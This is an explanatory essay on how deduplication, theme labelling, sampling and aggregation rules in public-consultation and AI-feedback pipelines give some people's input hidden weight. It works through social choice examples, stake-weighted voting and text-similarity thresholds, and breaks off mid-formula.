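# Hidden weighting in automated tools that sort and rank public input

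## How a sorting step becomes a weight

Governments ask the public for comments before they make rules, and AI companies ask people to judge how their models should answer. When thousands of people respond, staff and software sort the input by removing duplicates, grouping similar answers, attaching labels, moving some items up the reading queue and writing summaries. Decision-makers then work mostly from the sorted version. Each of these steps makes some people's input count for more and other people's for less, and when nobody chose that effect, it is hidden weighting.

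A single sorting step can give some people more influence than others. Suppose 900 people sign the same template letter about a proposed rule, and 100 others each write their own. The office uses software that merges identical texts, so officials see 101 texts instead of 1,000. If officials count every text equally, each person who wrote their own letter has as much influence as all 900 signers together, or 900 times as much as any one signer.

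Some terms make this easier to discuss. A *submission* is one item of input as received: a comment, a consultation response, a vote or a rating. A *pipeline* is the ordered series of steps, automated or manual, that turns submissions into the result decision-makers see. A *constituency* is a set of people who share an interest or position that the result may favour or neglect. The *counted unit* is whatever the pipeline treats as one. Merging changed it here from a person to a distinct text, and other pipelines count organisations or arguments. *Effective weight* puts a number on the outcome:

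effective weight = (constituency's share of influence) ÷ (constituency's share of the people who took part)

A value of 1 means that a constituency's share of the influence equals its share of the participants. The signers are 90% of the participants and hold 1/101 of the influence, so their effective weight is about 0.011. The letter-writers' effective weight is about 9.9. Both figures depend on each text counting equally, and an official who sees "900 copies" noted beside the template may well count it more heavily. The figures don't show whether the letter-writers deserve extra weight.

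### Small effects multiply

Real pipelines have many steps. A submission has to arrive, survive the removal of duplicates and spam, get a reading, receive a *theme* (a label for a recurring point) and make it into the report. Its chance of getting all the way through is a product:

P(reported) = P(received) × P(kept, if received) × P(read, if kept) × P(given a theme, if read) × P(reported, if given a theme)

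Suppose two constituencies each make up half of the participants, and at each of the five steps the second's chance of getting through is 10% lower than the first's. Its chance of getting through all five is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, of the first's. If influence means appearing in the report, the second constituency has an effective weight of 0.74, against 1.26 for the first. An auditor who checked any single step would find a 10% gap and might reasonably let it pass. Steps can also offset each other, so one biased step is weak evidence about the whole process. But later steps can't offset a step that reduces a constituency's chance to zero, because they only process what reaches them.

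The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) offers some evidence of this compounding. The tool uses large language models, the software behind chatbots, first to propose themes and then to assign them to responses. When human researchers supplied the themes, the tool's assignments scored 0.75 out of 1 against human ones, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. The evaluation also describes an earlier experiment by Francis and colleagues, in which a language model had to find the themes as well, and the best score was 0.45. The datasets and models differed, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is hard to dispute the department's explanation that the second step can't assign a theme the first step missed.

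### Three places where this happens

A US federal agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a proposal and take public comments. It has to consider the relevant matter in those comments, and courts expect a response to any comment that raises a significant issue. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, summarises these requirements. Most of the comments that outsiders can count go through regulations.gov. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026), by former federal officials Marcum and Paine, counts those published there in rulemaking dockets, the public files for each rule. The average was about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007, 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. The earliest figures are unreliable because agencies moved to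 the site gradually. The growth is very uneven, with a small number of dockets attracting huge, mobilised responses, and six-figure counts remain rare. Some agencies run their own systems, including the Federal Communications Commission, whose net neutrality proposals drew more than 20 million comments, largely from a bot scheme according to Marcum and Paine.

A UK department consults by publishing proposals and questions and inviting written answers. The UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018* says it should do so while the policy is still at a formative stage, and should take the responses into account. Courts enforce a duty of "conscientious consideration", the fourth Gunning principle, according to *Gunning*, a guide from The Consultation Institute, which sells training on the subject. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives figures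 of around 500 consultations a year and an estimated £20 million to analyse them. The Incubator is a government team that builds a tool called Consult, which it is testing on a small number of live consultations and plans to roll out more widely in 2027. The Department for Transport alone runs about 55 consultations a year, some with hundreds of thousands of responses, and its own tool had analysed 200,000 responses by the time it was evaluated.

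AI companies collect input differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and pick the better one. Engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the first model to score well on it. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles that a model uses to judge answers. A variant called Collective Constitutional AI takes the principles from a public process. The people giving feedback can be far fewer than the people affected. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers have recruited raters through services such as Mechanical Turk, and that in a basic set-up a single person ranks the answers to a given prompt. Fitting one reward model to many people's choices already combines their preferences, in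 a way these researchers consider rather opaque or flawed.

### Explicit and hidden weights

A weight is explicit if somebody has announced it and argued for it, and hidden if it is a side effect of a threshold, a category or a default setting. The same number can be either. *Better consultations, better evidence* (Colson and Geeson, 2017) reports UK civil servants saying that one response with new evidence may have more impact than a hundred objections without any. That weighting is steep, but it comes with a reason, so a campaigner who dislikes it knows what to argue against.

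Merging duplicates is often murkier. ACUS recommends a common deduplication tool for US agencies, meaning software that finds identical or near-identical comments and groups them. The same document expressly leaves open what consideration, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments on each side. So an agency can adopt the tool without ever settling the question that the tool's settings partly answer. Somebody still has to decide how similar two letters must be to count as copies. The Consultation Institute suggests a match of more than 80% across at least 50 words. If an office merged texts at that threshold, a signer who rewrote a quarter of the template would go from one nine-hundredth of a text to a whole one. (The Institute itself wants every signer in the headline total.)

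Merging form letters can reduce one side's weight far more than the other's, even when the rule for merging mentions neither side. In 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for federal grants. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, used a language model to label the position of each of the roughly 51,000 comments posted by July 9. About 94% opposed the rule. Form letters made up 16% of all comments, but about 2,500 of the 2,900 supportive comments came from a single form letter. On those rounded figures, merging the copies of each form letter into one comment would cut the supporters' share from about 6% to about 1%, or around a sixth of its original size, while the opponents' share would barely change. Opponents lead either way, and the article is plainly sympathetic to them.

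Rulemaking isn't a vote, which is a serious objection to treating any of this as a loss. Randolph May, a senior fellow of ACUS, attached a statement to its recommendation endorsing a colleague's warning against the "mistaken public belief" that comment counts work like a plebiscite. Marcum and Paine also point out that the law doesn't require agencies to consider volume. If only arguments matter, then 900 copies of one argument deserve one reading, and the signers have lost nothing they were entitled to. This is right as far as it goes, and it means that the argument is the proper unit to count. But an agency that cares only about arguments still has to find them, and the steps that decide what gets read and labelled affect which ones it finds. Counts also have influence outside the agency, as a form field on regulations.gov showed.

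Until September 2026, a commenter who attached a file on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's public total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the total went from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on the OMB grant rule as a measure of public interest, but that rule's docket holds 164,654 posted comments. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, presumably didn't intend to let one person count as a million.

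### What people did before, and what software changes

Manual processing has hidden weights too. Colson and Geeson found that at the UK's medicines regulator, someone on the policy team reads each response and logs it in a table with a two- or three-line summary. Most policy leads then work from the summary. A respondent's main point is more likely to reach the summary if it is at the top of a searchable file than if it is on page nine of a scanned letter. Trade associations often had the most impact, because they tended to present the most evidence in a usable format. Some teams set campaign letters aside and read the standard text once, while others had no agreed approach and read every copy in case someone had edited it. These findings come from a dozen interviews on the government side, mostly about one regulator and its parent department, so they show that such habits exist but not how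 common they are.

Sampling is another manual practice that gives some points more weight than others. Analysts typically build their list of themes from a sample of responses, and guidance at the Department for Transport recommends 100 to 200. If 1% of respondents make a point, the chance that a random sample of 100 misses it is 37% (0.99^100), and for a sample of 200 it is 13%. In a consultation with 100,000 responses, that 1% is a thousand people, and their point may never be listed as a theme. Careful analysts reduce this risk by adding themes as they read, but for larger consultations they sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses.

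Human readers are also inconsistent. In a test reported in *Consult*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), two policy advisers labelled the same responses, and their themes agreed only 62% of the time. They also made procedural errors, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place, in 29 of 1,200 cases. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a larger test, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses about disability benefits. It found that the reviewers differed from one another more than the software differed from them.

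Software can process every response, which removes the sampling problem. It also treats every response the same way, which avoids the more or less random unfairness of inconsistent readers but can disadvantage the same people every time. If ten people split a pile of responses and one of them habitually overlooks a certain point, the group making that point loses about a tenth of its mentions. If a single program processes the whole pile and overlooks the point, the group loses all of them. A program can also repeat the error across far more responses than any one clerk could read.

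One advantage of a program is that outsiders can sometimes inspect its settings. Marcum and Haddad compared archived copies of the website's code to find when the comment-count field disappeared. It was there at 12:15 pm on September 4 and gone by 3:14 pm. Nobody could date a change in a clerk's habits that precisely. The UK team has published the code behind Consult, including the steps that merge similar themes. But a published setting only helps if someone looks at it. One docket, about a maintenance order for a single aircraft model, closed in November 2025 with 656,575 comments received and four posted, and the field remained for another ten months. The code is also only part of the system, and DSIT itself lists the opaque decision-making of the underlying language model as a risk.

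### Social choice and the swap test

The theory that bears most directly on all this is older than the software. Social choice theory studies rules that turn many people's preferences into one result. Its modern form dates from the 1950s, and one of its basic lessons is that the rule can matter as much as the preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
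|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under Borda count, each voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six, and passes those ballots on to the voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11 and wins. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the results form a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins. Three legitimate rules therefore produce three different winners from the same ballots.

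All three rules satisfy *anonymity*, meaning that the result doesn't change if two voters swap ballots. This is the usual way to state that a rule favours no voter, and it excludes any scheme in which some ballots count for more because of who cast them.

Passing the test doesn't rule out the weight in the template-letter example. If one signer and one letter-writer swap envelopes, the office still receives 900 copies of the template and 100 individual letters, and still ends up with the same 101 texts. The merging rule therefore passes, yet it gives each letter-writer 900 times the influence of each signer, because the weight depends on the form of the text and not on the name attached to it. A pipeline can treat all names alike and still give constituencies very unequal influence if one relies on templates and the other doesn't.

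The swap test does detect favour based on identity. Companies, trade associations and patient advocates told Colson and Geeson of a perception that who says something matters more than what they say, while civil servants said they were looking for evidence. The two accounts imply different answers to whether a trade association's analysis would have had the same effect if a patient had sent it in, word for word, and the interviews can't show which answer is right. A failed swap test isn't always a fault, either. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers might have reason to give more weight to experienced raters, or less to raters whom others have influenced, and they leave open whether the norms of democratic voting should apply to AI development.

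## Deciding whose input should count, and for how much

If 900 people sign a template letter and 100 others each write their own, how much influence each group should have depends on why the office asked for comments. An office looking for mistakes in a draft rule needs to hear about each mistake once, while an office that wants to know how many residents would accept a new bus timetable needs to count residents. ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a guide for organisations that run consultations, puts agreeing on a purpose before deciding whom to engage. That order seems right because nobody can call a weight wrong without a purpose to judge it against.

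### What the input is for

If the purpose is to gather evidence and arguments, the unit to count is the distinct argument or fact, and a second copy adds nothing. If the purpose is to measure preferences, the unit is the person, and the total is meaningful only relative to a known population. If the purpose is to give affected people a hearing, the unit is also the person, but a total is the wrong measure, because an office that ignores 100 objectors can't make up for it by listening carefully to 900 supporters.

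If the office is reading the letters for evidence, it has at most 101 texts to consider, and fewer arguments than that if the letter-writers repeat one another. If it wants to learn people's preferences, it has responses from 1,000 people, who may or may not resemble those who stayed silent. If it aims to give people a hearing, it owes all 1,000 an answer, though one published reply to the template could serve for 900 of them.

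US rulemaking mixes these purposes. *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Corcoran, 2023) identifies four functions of the comment process: making rules more accurate, giving courts a record to review, making the rules democratically legitimate, and honouring each commenter's "right to be taken seriously". Corcoran expects language software to help with accuracy and court review, because it can bring together points scattered across a huge docket. But individual comments and minority positions may get less attention, which matters for legitimacy and for being taken seriously. The same software could therefore help with one purpose and hurt another, and an agency that hasn't ranked its purposes can't tell whether the software has helped overall.

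### Rulemaking isn't a vote, but numbers can be informative

The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind most US rulemaking, lets interested people submit "data, views, or arguments". Agencies only have to answer significant comments, and there is no sharp test of significance. Corcoran cites a federal appeals court that described a significant point as one that is relevant to the decision and that, if accepted, would require a change to the rule or cast doubt on whether the agency's position is reasonable. Speculation with no facts or policy reasons behind it doesn't qualify. If a court finds that the agency failed to consider and answer a significant point, it must set the rule aside as arbitrary and capricious.

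Nothing in that description depends on how many people make the point. Stuart Shapiro, a former OMB official, predicts in STAT's *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026) that no administration will let comment totals affect its final decision.

Still, the statute lists "views" next to data. Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021) that agencies can't legally refuse to consider comments that only express a view. Many rules depend on value judgments. The Bureau of Land Management has to balance recreation and scenery against mining and logging, and one disability rule raised the question of what a nearby accessible bathroom means for a wheelchair user's dignity. Mendelson argues that a large number of comments can alert an agency to a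 perspective it overlooked, a pocket of resistance or a widespread misunderstanding, though she doesn't want rulemaking to be a vote.

Public comments can affect what an agency does even when the commenters don't get what they asked for. The best example is a Clinton-era rulemaking about on-off switches for airbags. Many people wrote in with largely unfounded fears about airbags and asked to be allowed to turn them off. The Department of Transportation convened focus groups and concluded that a public information campaign would be better for safety than letting everyone turn off their airbags.

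How much we can learn from a comment count depends on how much effort commenting took and who heard they could comment. Someone who writes three pages probably cares a lot. Someone who sends a prepared letter may care just as much, but sending it is weaker evidence of that. Mendelson points out that companies also pay professionals to draft their comments, so borrowed wording is no reason to dismiss anyone. It is harder to judge how many people share a concern than how strongly they feel it, because the count doesn't include the total number of people affected. Ten thousand objections could come from most of those people or from a tiny fraction of them. A large count is therefore decent evidence that a problem exists, but poor evidence of how many people share it.

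### Three decisions that designers can't avoid

No statute specifies whose views AI developers should consider when they want a model to follow society's values. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, splits the problem into three decisions: who or what gets a say (*standing*), how to find out what each of them values (*measurement*), and how to combine the answers into one view that the system can act on (*aggregation*).

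Baum argues that developers can't stay neutral by letting the AI work out what society wants, because society has no single view for the AI to find. The answer depends on the three decisions, which somebody has to make before the process starts. Even a process that can change its own membership needs initial members to make the change, as when American men voted to give women the vote.

Each decision can change the result a great deal. A self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives no standing to the people who breathe its fumes. If one occupant is an environmentalist who drives fast, the car will learn to speed if it watches her drive, and to save energy if it asks her how she ought to drive. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies on how people value the future, whose estimates range from valuing future gains more than present ones to giving future gains no value.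 Much of the spread appears to come from differences in method. Aggregation mattered for Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up obscenities from a vocal minority who kept talking to it. Baum thinks counting each person once might have worked better.

Baum concludes from this that the case for building AI on society's combined views is weak, and that the three decisions deserve more attention than the choice between consulting society and picking an ethical theory. The second conclusion is more convincing than the first. A developer who chooses the participants and then counts them equally still has less control over the result than one who writes the values alone, and Baum accepts that consultation can reduce how far designers impose their own views. But consultation can't eliminate the designers' influence, so "the public decided" never fully explains what a system does. Kevin Baum and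 Slavkovik add in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on aligning AI with human values often combines people's views only implicitly or indirectly, which makes these decisions easy to miss.

### Equal weight or weight by stakes

The default is to count everyone equally. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* notes that political theorists widely consider this the defining feature of democracy, and traces it to the idea that all human beings have equal worth. Equal weight is also easy to check, because anyone can compare the number of votes with the number of people. But it doesn't account for some people having far more to lose than others. An equal vote would approve a road scheme that made 60 residents slightly better off and put a motorway past the bedroom windows of another 40.

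Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), would distribute power in proportion to people's stakes rather than equally. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, and feeling strongly about it isn't enough. Many existing arrangements look like this. Towns decide town matters, shareholders vote according to their shares, and nobody gets to vote on what another person believes. On this account, equal votes in a national election are a special case that makes sense because citizens' stakes are roughly equal.

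Part of their argument is about respect and autonomy. Giving equal power to people who are barely affected leaves the seriously affected at their mercy. The other part is a theorem. Let I(x) be how well off a person is under option x. Let f be a function that rises more slowly the better off someone already is, so that a gain counts for more if it goes to someone badly off. In a vote between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

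|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests, the votes for x add up to the total gains from choosing x over y, and the votes for y add up to the total losses. So x wins exactly when the sum of f(I) over everyone is higher under x than under y. Because these sums can be ranked from highest to lowest, this rule never produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

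Suppose that under the road scheme each of the 60 residents gains 1 and each of the 40 loses 3. An equal vote approves the scheme by 60 to 40. With f(I) = I, which gives no priority to the badly off, the weighted vote rejects it by 120 to 60. Using the square root for f gives the badly off priority. Someone who goes from 1 to 4 then has a vote of weight 1, and someone who goes from 16 to 19 has a vote of weight 0.36, although both gain 3.

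Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we can often tell roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option they prefer, so we can weight votes by stakes without already knowing the best option. This works well for a new flight path, where distance from the runway is a decent guide, but badly if respondents have to report their own stakes, because everyone has a reason to exaggerate. The theorem also requires new weights for every pair of options, which would be tedious in practice, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey present their principle as a general guide, not an exact formula. Even supporters of unequal votes disagree about the details. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that these weights face serious objections and defend a rival criterion based on personal autonomy. A consultation could avoid most of these problems by reporting the answers of people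 under the flight path separately, which takes their stakes seriously without putting a number on them.

### Evidence and disadvantage

The UK civil servants who told Colson and Geeson that one response with new evidence may outweigh a hundred objections were weighting by quality. For some questions, this is hard to dispute. If everyone wants a bridge to stay up, one engineer's calculation should count for more than a thousand guesses. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that better-informed people may have more power when everyone has the same interests and only their knowledge differs.

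John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes because he thought they understood the issues better and could be more impartial. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this kind of weighting when interests conflict, because knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests, or any particular wish to advance them. Experts can still have more influence by giving reasons that persuade others. In a consultation, a strong argument may persuade the official who reads it, but its author shouldn't count for more in a tally of who supports the plan.

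Evidence also costs money. A trade association can commission a study and a tenant usually can't, and there are signs that agencies respond more to sophisticated commenters. So weighting comments by evidence can give wealthier commenters more influence even if every official is fair. One defence is that treating a weak argument as strong won't improve the rule, and that officials should instead help poorer groups produce evidence or collect it themselves. Officials can also take a broader view of what counts as evidence. Mendelson thinks it should surely matter that a person commenting on a disability rule uses a prosthetic leg, or that a person commenting on air quality lives among several factories.

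Giving extra weight to disadvantaged people can mean correcting for their underrepresentation or giving them more than an equal share of influence. If a group makes up 10% of the affected population but only 4% of the respondents, an analyst can scale up its answers until it has 10% of the influence. This gives equal weight to each person in the affected population instead of each respondent. The case for more than an equal share is that a given gain matters more to badly off people, or that they have so little power elsewhere. The function f gives them this larger share in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, and Guerrero, in *Power Inversion Democracy*, also questions whether equal votes should be the default.

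Giving anyone more than an equal share needs much more justification. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that linking votes to wealth has a long history, although the old systems favoured people with property. They leave open whether giving poor people more votes would be a good remedy for an unequal society. Somebody would have to decide who counts as disadvantaged, and the label could be wrong or insulting. Brighouse and Fleurbaey face a similar difficulty over whether people with poor moral judgement should have less power. They answer that a system should use only measures that can be defended in public, such as an age limit for children, and should treat everyone above the threshold equally. By that standard, household income is a better basis for extra weight than an official's impression of who seems vulnerable.

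### Letting the participants set the weights

Another option is to ask the people involved how much each group should count. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Its staff decided by hand where each donation went, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest charity saves the volunteer drivers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food tends to stay there.

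The researchers worked with staff, charities, volunteers and donors for a year. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary charities, described by details such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation, and chose which charity in each pair should get the food. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and those who finished every stage chose whichever of the two represented them better. For each new donation, every model ranks all the charities that could take it, and a Borda count combines the rankings.

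All but one of the participants wanted a group's influence to depend on its role. Lee and colleagues averaged the shares that participants proposed and divided each group's votes evenly among its models. The last column here applies the formula for effective weight to their figures, treating each model as one participant:

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 3.5 |
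| Charities | 8 | 24% | 0.7 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 0.7 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 0.4 |

A staff member's model therefore has more than eight times as many votes as a donor's. Thirteen of the 15 participants gave the staff the largest share, because the staff run the operation and know the whole system. Fourteen of 15, including the donors themselves, put donors last or joint last, because donors have no further part once they have handed over the food. The reason for favouring the staff is mostly competence, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't accept as grounds for more formal power. The reason for giving donors less is closer to an argument about stakes. The participants seem to have been comfortable using both.

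The clients who eat the food had no vote, although they arguably have the most at stake. Charity staff spoke for them instead. The researchers explain that clients generally don't know how the food reaches the charity, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. These are understandable reasons for a first trial, and the team planned to include clients later. But the participants decided only how to combine people's input, after the researchers had decided whose input to include. A group with clients in it might have chosen different weights.

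The resulting algorithm did well in a simulation with 1,760 past donations. On the Gini index, where 0 means that every charity gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one charity gets them all, it scored 42, against 68 for the human dispatchers. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. But the researchers compared the algorithm only with human dispatchers and random allocation. They didn't run the same 23 models with equal votes, so the weights themselves may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

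### What is wrong with hiding a good weight

One volunteer in the Pittsburgh study cared most about poverty, income and access to food. The researchers showed participants the average model for each group, and she saw that the staff gave these factors much less weight than she did. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the organisation less. This is better seen as the system working than as a reason for administrators to keep such differences quiet, because she had found a real disagreement and could now raise it.

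Even when merging template letters is exactly right for an office's purpose, failing to disclose it does damage. Signers who knew about the merging might have added a paragraph about their own experience. Outsiders can't contest the setting either, so nobody will notice when the office reuses it in a consultation where it's wrong. And if the weight came from a default that no one chose, no one has to defend it. The office can present the result as public opinion even though the software partly shaped it.

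In *Should Mass Comments Count?*, Mendelson (2013) replies to scholars who are more sceptical about mass comments. She reports that both sides, despite disagreeing about the right weight, consider it critical for agencies to be candid about how they treat these comments. ACUS likewise advises agencies to tell the public their policies on using them.

The main argument for secrecy is that people will game any rule they can see. If a campaign learns how similar two letters must be for the software to merge them, it can tell its supporters how many words to change. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum raises a similar worry about AI systems that follow society's values, which people could bias by changing what society values or even who belongs to it. Lee and colleagues think their system would be hard to game because each person's model affects many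 unpredictable decisions. A merging threshold lacks this protection, so the worry is serious. But secrecy mostly works against ordinary commenters, because a well-funded campaign can hire someone who knows how agencies handle letters. An office could announce in advance whether it will count each person once or each argument once, and publish the exact threshold after comments close.

### Who is in the pool

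Every standard so far applies only to the people who take part, and an open call draws volunteers. US agencies have little choice but to accept whoever comes forward, because the law lets any interested person comment. An open call works reasonably well for gathering evidence, since someone who knows about a flaw in a rule has a reason to speak up if they hear about the consultation, but it can be badly misleading as a measure of preferences. In Pittsburgh, 412 Food Rescue emailed its contacts, and the researchers chose participants from those who replied while trying to include a mix of organisations. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a background survey had at least a bachelor's degree.

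The alternative is to recruit a sample. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers start with the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect, and choose a subset whose feedback would lead to roughly the same result as asking everyone. They point to research on selecting citizens' assemblies and to stratified sampling, which divides the population into groups and samples from each. Stakeholders could also elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust.

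Recruited samples still come out uneven, because some groups are harder to reach or more likely to decline. The usual repair is *post-stratification*, which gives each respondent in a group the weight

weight = (group's share of the population) ÷ (group's share of the sample)

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but 4% of a sample of 1,000. Its 40 members each get a weight of 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, and the other 960 respondents each get 90 ÷ 96, or about 0.94. The group now has 40 × 2.5 = 100 of the 1,000 weighted answers, which matches its share of the population. Its effective weight is also 2.5, because it has 10% of the influence and 4% of the participants. So an effective weight far from 1 isn't always a fault, and in this case equal treatment of the whole population requires it.

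The price is precision. A standard approximation for the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise estimate, is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,093.75, so the effective sample size is about 914, a modest loss of precision from the 1,000 interviews the office paid for. Using finer groups can reduce precision much more. If a group is 2% of the population and only one of its members answers, that person gets a weight of 20, their opinions make up 2% of the result, and the effective sample size drops to about 735.

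Weighting also assumes that the members of a group who answered resemble those who didn't. Suppose half of the 10% group supports a proposal, but supporters were keener to respond, so 75% of its 40 respondents are in favour. Among everyone else, support is 40% in both the population and the sample. True support in the whole population is 41%. The unweighted sample gives 41.4%, which is close only by luck, and the weighted one gives 43.5%. Weighting makes the estimate worse here because it gives more influence to respondents who weren't typical of their group. An analyst can't detect this from the sample alone.

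This is a bigger problem with volunteers, because whether people take part is often closely tied to what they think. Even if an office weights the responses to an open consultation to match the census on age and region, it may still have heard mostly from people who were angry enough to write. If nobody from a group responds, the group's share of the sample is zero and the formula can't produce a weight for it. In Pittsburgh, no choice of weights could have given a vote to the people who eat the food.

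## Counting identical and near-identical submissions

An office that receives a large batch of comments usually starts by looking for copies. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Biden, wrote that one agency used a deduplication tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. Hardly anyone thinks officials should read the same letter thousands of times. But the office still has to decide which texts are copies of one another and how much weight a group of copies gets, and software that simply deletes duplicates makes both decisions at once.

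### Finding the copies

The simplest method is exact matching. The software converts each text to lowercase, removes punctuation and extra spaces, turns the result into a short code called a hash, and groups texts with the same hash. This method misses copies that differ by even a single typo, or by a name typed into the body of the letter.

To catch near-copies, the software needs a measure of overlap. A common one cuts each text into every run of, say, three consecutive words and compares the two sets of runs. The *Jaccard similarity* of texts A and B is

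J(A, B) = (number of runs found in both texts) ÷ (number of runs found in at least one)

The comments "please withdraw this rule because it harms local food banks" and "please withdraw this rule because it harms small rural clinics" each have ten words, and therefore eight runs of three consecutive words. They share the first five runs, from "please withdraw this" to "because it harms", and differ in the last three. Together they contain 11 distinct runs, so their Jaccard similarity (J), the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs, is 5/11, or about 0.45. Only the words that differ identify who would be harmed.

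The measure can give odd results for longer letters. Suppose a campaign's template has 200 words, and so 198 runs. One supporter keeps all of it and adds 40 words about her own clinic. Her version has 238 runs, 198 of them from the template, so J is 198/238, or 0.83. Another supporter adds no information but swaps 20 scattered words for synonyms. Each swap breaks three runs, which leaves 138 in common out of 258, so J is 0.53. At a threshold of 0.8, the software merges the first letter with the template, despite its new information, and keeps the second as a separate submission. Worse, changing "support" to "oppose" once in the middle of the template only lowers J to 0.97, so the software would also merge letters from a rival campaign that made that change.

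A better measure for template letters is the share of the template's runs that appear in the comment. That share is 100% for the comment from the woman who wrote about her clinic, and the software can then remove the template and pass on the remaining 40 words. ACUS mentions a version of this, in which agencies post only the non-identical content of such comments.

Comparing every pair of texts is slow, since 51,000 comments form 1.3 billion pairs. Large systems often estimate J with a technique called MinHash, which assigns a random number to every run and records the lowest number in each text. The chance that two texts have the same lowest number equals J, so the share of matches over many repetitions gives an estimate. With 128 repetitions and a true J of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.035, so whether the software merges a pair close to the threshold depends partly on chance.

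Overlap in wording misses paraphrases. An *embedding* model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two text embeddings point in the same direction. Comparing embeddings can find a letter that someone has completely reworded. It can also group letters from two nurses who have never met and noticed the same problem independently, or from two people who take opposite sides on the same clause. Long stretches of shared wording are good evidence of a common source, but shared meaning is only evidence of agreement. An office should want to count agreement between people who haven't influenced one another.

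The CDO Council (2021), a body of federal chief data officers, used separate tools for these methods in a pilot with agencies that included the Environmental Protection Agency and the Forest Service. One tool matched text to group duplicates and near-duplicates. Another grouped comments with similar ideas so that the right specialist could review them together. In the Council's illustration, nine comments represent 267. Grouping by idea is a sensible way to divide up the reading but would be a bad way to count comments, because it would understate how many people had reached the same position on their own.

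### Setting the threshold

A loose threshold, which merges texts that are only fairly similar, mostly hurts people who personalised a template. It also affects people who copied a few sentences from a professional association's guidance or quoted the rule at length before criticising it. A strict threshold helps campaigns that can vary their wording. For example, the biomedical federation FASEB (2026) offered opponents of the OMB grant rule a comment builder, made with AI, that had enough combinations of language that no two comments should be identical.

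Even the strictest threshold makes some mistakes. Two hundred people might each type "I oppose this rule" without any campaign, and their texts would be identical. The Consultation Institute's suggested minimum of 50 matching words would avoid this mistake.

Chained matches are a less obvious problem, because many programs put two texts in the same group if a series of similar texts connects them. Suppose a letter with 100 runs passes through ten people, each of whom replaces ten of the original runs with new ones. Neighbouring versions share 90 runs out of 110, so J is 0.82 and a threshold of 0.8 links them. After five changes, the latest version shares 50 runs out of 150 with the original, for a J of 0.33. After ten, it shares none. The software still puts all 11 versions in one group, so an official who reads only the first won't learn what the last one says.

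Requiring every pair in a group to pass the threshold prevents chaining, and so does comparing each text with one fixed representative. But a single campaign may then split into several groups. In this example, only the version right after the original would join the original's group, because the next one's similarity to the original is already down to 0.67. An office that only wants to save reading time can tolerate a few extra groups, so it should generally prefer splitting to chaining.

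### What a group of copies is worth

Finding a group of n copies doesn't settle how much it should count for. A simple family of rules gives the group a weight of

n^a

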